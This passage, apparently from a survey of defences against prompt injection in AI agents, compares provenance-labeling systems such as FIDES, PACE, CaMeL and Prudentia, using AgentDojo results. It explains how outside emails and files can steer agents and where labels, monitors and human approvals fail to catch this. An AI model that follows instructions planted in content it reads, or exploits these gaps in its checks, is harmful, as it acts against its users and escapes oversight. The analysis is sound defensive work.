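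FIDES can also limit what the second model returns. For example, if the planner has to check whether an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no. That answer holds too little information to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. But an outsider can still influence the answer, just as they can influence the yes-or-no flag in Rajani, Garg and Rezk's model.

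If the labels and policies are right, FIDES prevents secret data from flowing directly to a public place. It doesn't prevent somebody from inferring a secret from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical, because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. An agent fits that description, since any text it reads can change what it does.

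Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a plain agent on AgentDojo, both using GPT-4o. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. Averaged over AgentDojo's four areas, the plain agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. When both agents used checks, FIDES's lead grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a stronger model.

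FIDES was supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an outsider could have altered those files. The user did want the agent to follow those instructions, but the label can't show that.

### PACE: checking the source and the request together

Li and colleagues' own system, PACE, combines provenance with the kind of per-call authorisation that ScopeGate and DelegateGuard provide. It records the values that enter a task and where each came from, and compares the values in every proposed call with that record, which it can add to but never rewrite. Separately, PACE uses the user's authenticated request to determine what the agent may do, including the resources, values and budget it may use, and nothing a model writes can widen these permissions.

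An experiment with Qwen on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases tested the two checks separately:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither check | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Source check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

A rule that blocks risky calls whenever outside data may have influenced them is too strict to use alone. The permission check stopped every attack by itself, so this experiment shows no security benefit from adding provenance. AgentDojo's attackers generally want something the user never requested, which a permission check can catch. The early payment to a regular supplier would be a better test of whether provenance helps, because it lies within what the manager asked for and is therefore harder for a permission check to catch.

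On the full AgentDojo set, the most successful attacks got past PACE 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of the time with the three models. PACE lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by at most three percentage points. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though with only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

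Li and colleagues' proofs apply to a stricter version of their system than the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that the source check has blocked if the permission check accepts it, and can repair some calls without checking them again. They therefore measured the small loss in completed tasks on a system without the full guarantee. The proofs also don't cover text that a model has reworded in a way that breaks its connection to the record.

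### When one agent passes text to another

Labels protect a system only if every handover preserves them. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent gives work to others and each agent runs CaMeL separately. When the first agent puts outside text into its instructions to a second, the text arrives without its label. The second agent treats the whole message as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the outside text as a trusted instruction.

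Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The second agent's planner reads only the instructions, and the data arrives with its labels attached. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but multi-CaMeL removes a vulnerability that would otherwise break CaMeL's guarantee. Agents also complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

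### What a safety tool should know about its input

Monitors, approval systems and credential brokers are in much the same position as the second agent. They receive material from an agent and have to decide how much of it to believe. Some of it the agent wrote itself, some came from outside, and some the surrounding system recorded. Suppose the payroll manager asks an agent to update employees' postal addresses, and the agent proposes changing one employee's bank account. An approval system might receive this:

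| Information | Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The employee has confirmed the change" | The agent | Only that the agent wrote it |
| The new account number | An email from outside the company | The value to compare with payroll records |
| "Update the postal addresses" | The manager, who is logged in | What the manager requested |
| The agent opened the email just before proposing the change | The system's log | The order of events |

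If the sources are marked, the approval system can detect that the manager never mentioned bank accounts and that the only evidence of the employee's consent is the agent's own statement. Without those marks, all four could look like facts. A credential broker could use the same information to withhold its key when an account number came from an outside email. A secret manager could check the agent's description of its task against the user's request.

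Some published designs do part of this. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations and the tool results from its automatic approver. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Google's browser. A separate model approves or rejects each action that the browsing agent proposes, and it receives only information about the action, not the raw web page. The functions that decide which websites the agent may use are also shielded from web content. Text on a web page therefore can't reach these checks directly, but the agent has read the page and writes the proposal, so the page can still affect what the approver receives.

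Leaving material out of a safety tool's input protects the tool but also removes evidence. Labels showing where text came from would let the tool use outside text as evidence without treating it as an instruction. The text could still mislead a model that reads it, so ordinary code should enforce the most important rules. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers sensitive records, their owners and their permitted recipients before work begins. The system runs a check whenever the agent tries to write or share something, even if someone has already deceived the agent.

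PACE comes closest to keeping an independent record for a safety tool. It logs whether each call ran or was blocked and what effect it had, and another program can recheck a decision from this log without rerunning the agent. Microsoft has done the most to show people the labels. According to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), its agent-building toolkit now includes FIDES as an experimental feature, and the approval prompt names both the tool and the label that caused the block. No published design seems to give a monitor the full set of distinctions in the payroll example.

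The labels can also be wrong. In Microsoft's toolkit, a data source that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which marks all content from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private repository, the complaint would count as trusted.

### When everything becomes untrusted

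Microsoft warns that after one untrusted item enters an agent's conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes that item. An agent that reads email or web pages reaches this point almost immediately. Every consequential action then needs an exception, and the "untrusted" label no longer helps distinguish a dangerous action from a routine one.

FIDES delays this by hiding text in variables. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs contributed to a result and drops the labels of the others. In its AgentDojo test, a policy using these narrower labels blocked all 34 attack calls. However, the method kept the labels of only "almost all" the inputs that mattered to attacks, so it gives up some certainty to reduce false alarms. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also suggests narrowing labels by trusting some outside material, such as official documentation,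 more when its source has signed it.

### Summaries of outside text

A summary has to keep the labels of everything it summarises. Otherwise, an agent could turn a stranger's text into trusted text by having it summarised. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to its reading model, whose output is never more trusted than its input.

The label doesn't make the summary accurate. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could contain an instruction to write an empty summary. FIDES would still let the agent send that summary if the policy permits untrusted text in messages. Requiring trusted text would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of ordinary email. The recipient should at least be able to see that the summary came from outside material.

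### Accurate records of a mistaken request

Provenance also doesn't help if the user asks for the wrong thing or the planning model misunderstands the request. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user and the planner as trusted, so the resulting action is labeled as trusted too. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious without opening its description, which was hidden because it was untrusted. The agent then changed the password, which FIDES allowed because the agent had read only trusted data. The test counted the task as completed, although the agent had skipped the most useful evidence.

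### Asking for fewer exceptions

People have to approve whatever the labels block, and Willison worries about approval fatigue. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that comparisons with undefended agents are unfair, because a cautious company would require a person to approve those agents' consequential actions anyway. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each kind of agent completed with the model o3-mini. They also tested their own system, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies:

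| | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels save people work. But the comparison assumes that an action needs no human approval once it passes the policy check. Kolluri and colleagues accept that companies may still want a person to catch the model's own mistakes.

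Prudentia also lets a user approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can then do all ten. Endorsing the email also marks everything in it as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice and stop an attack, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Showing where each instruction came from might help people notice an attack, though Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.
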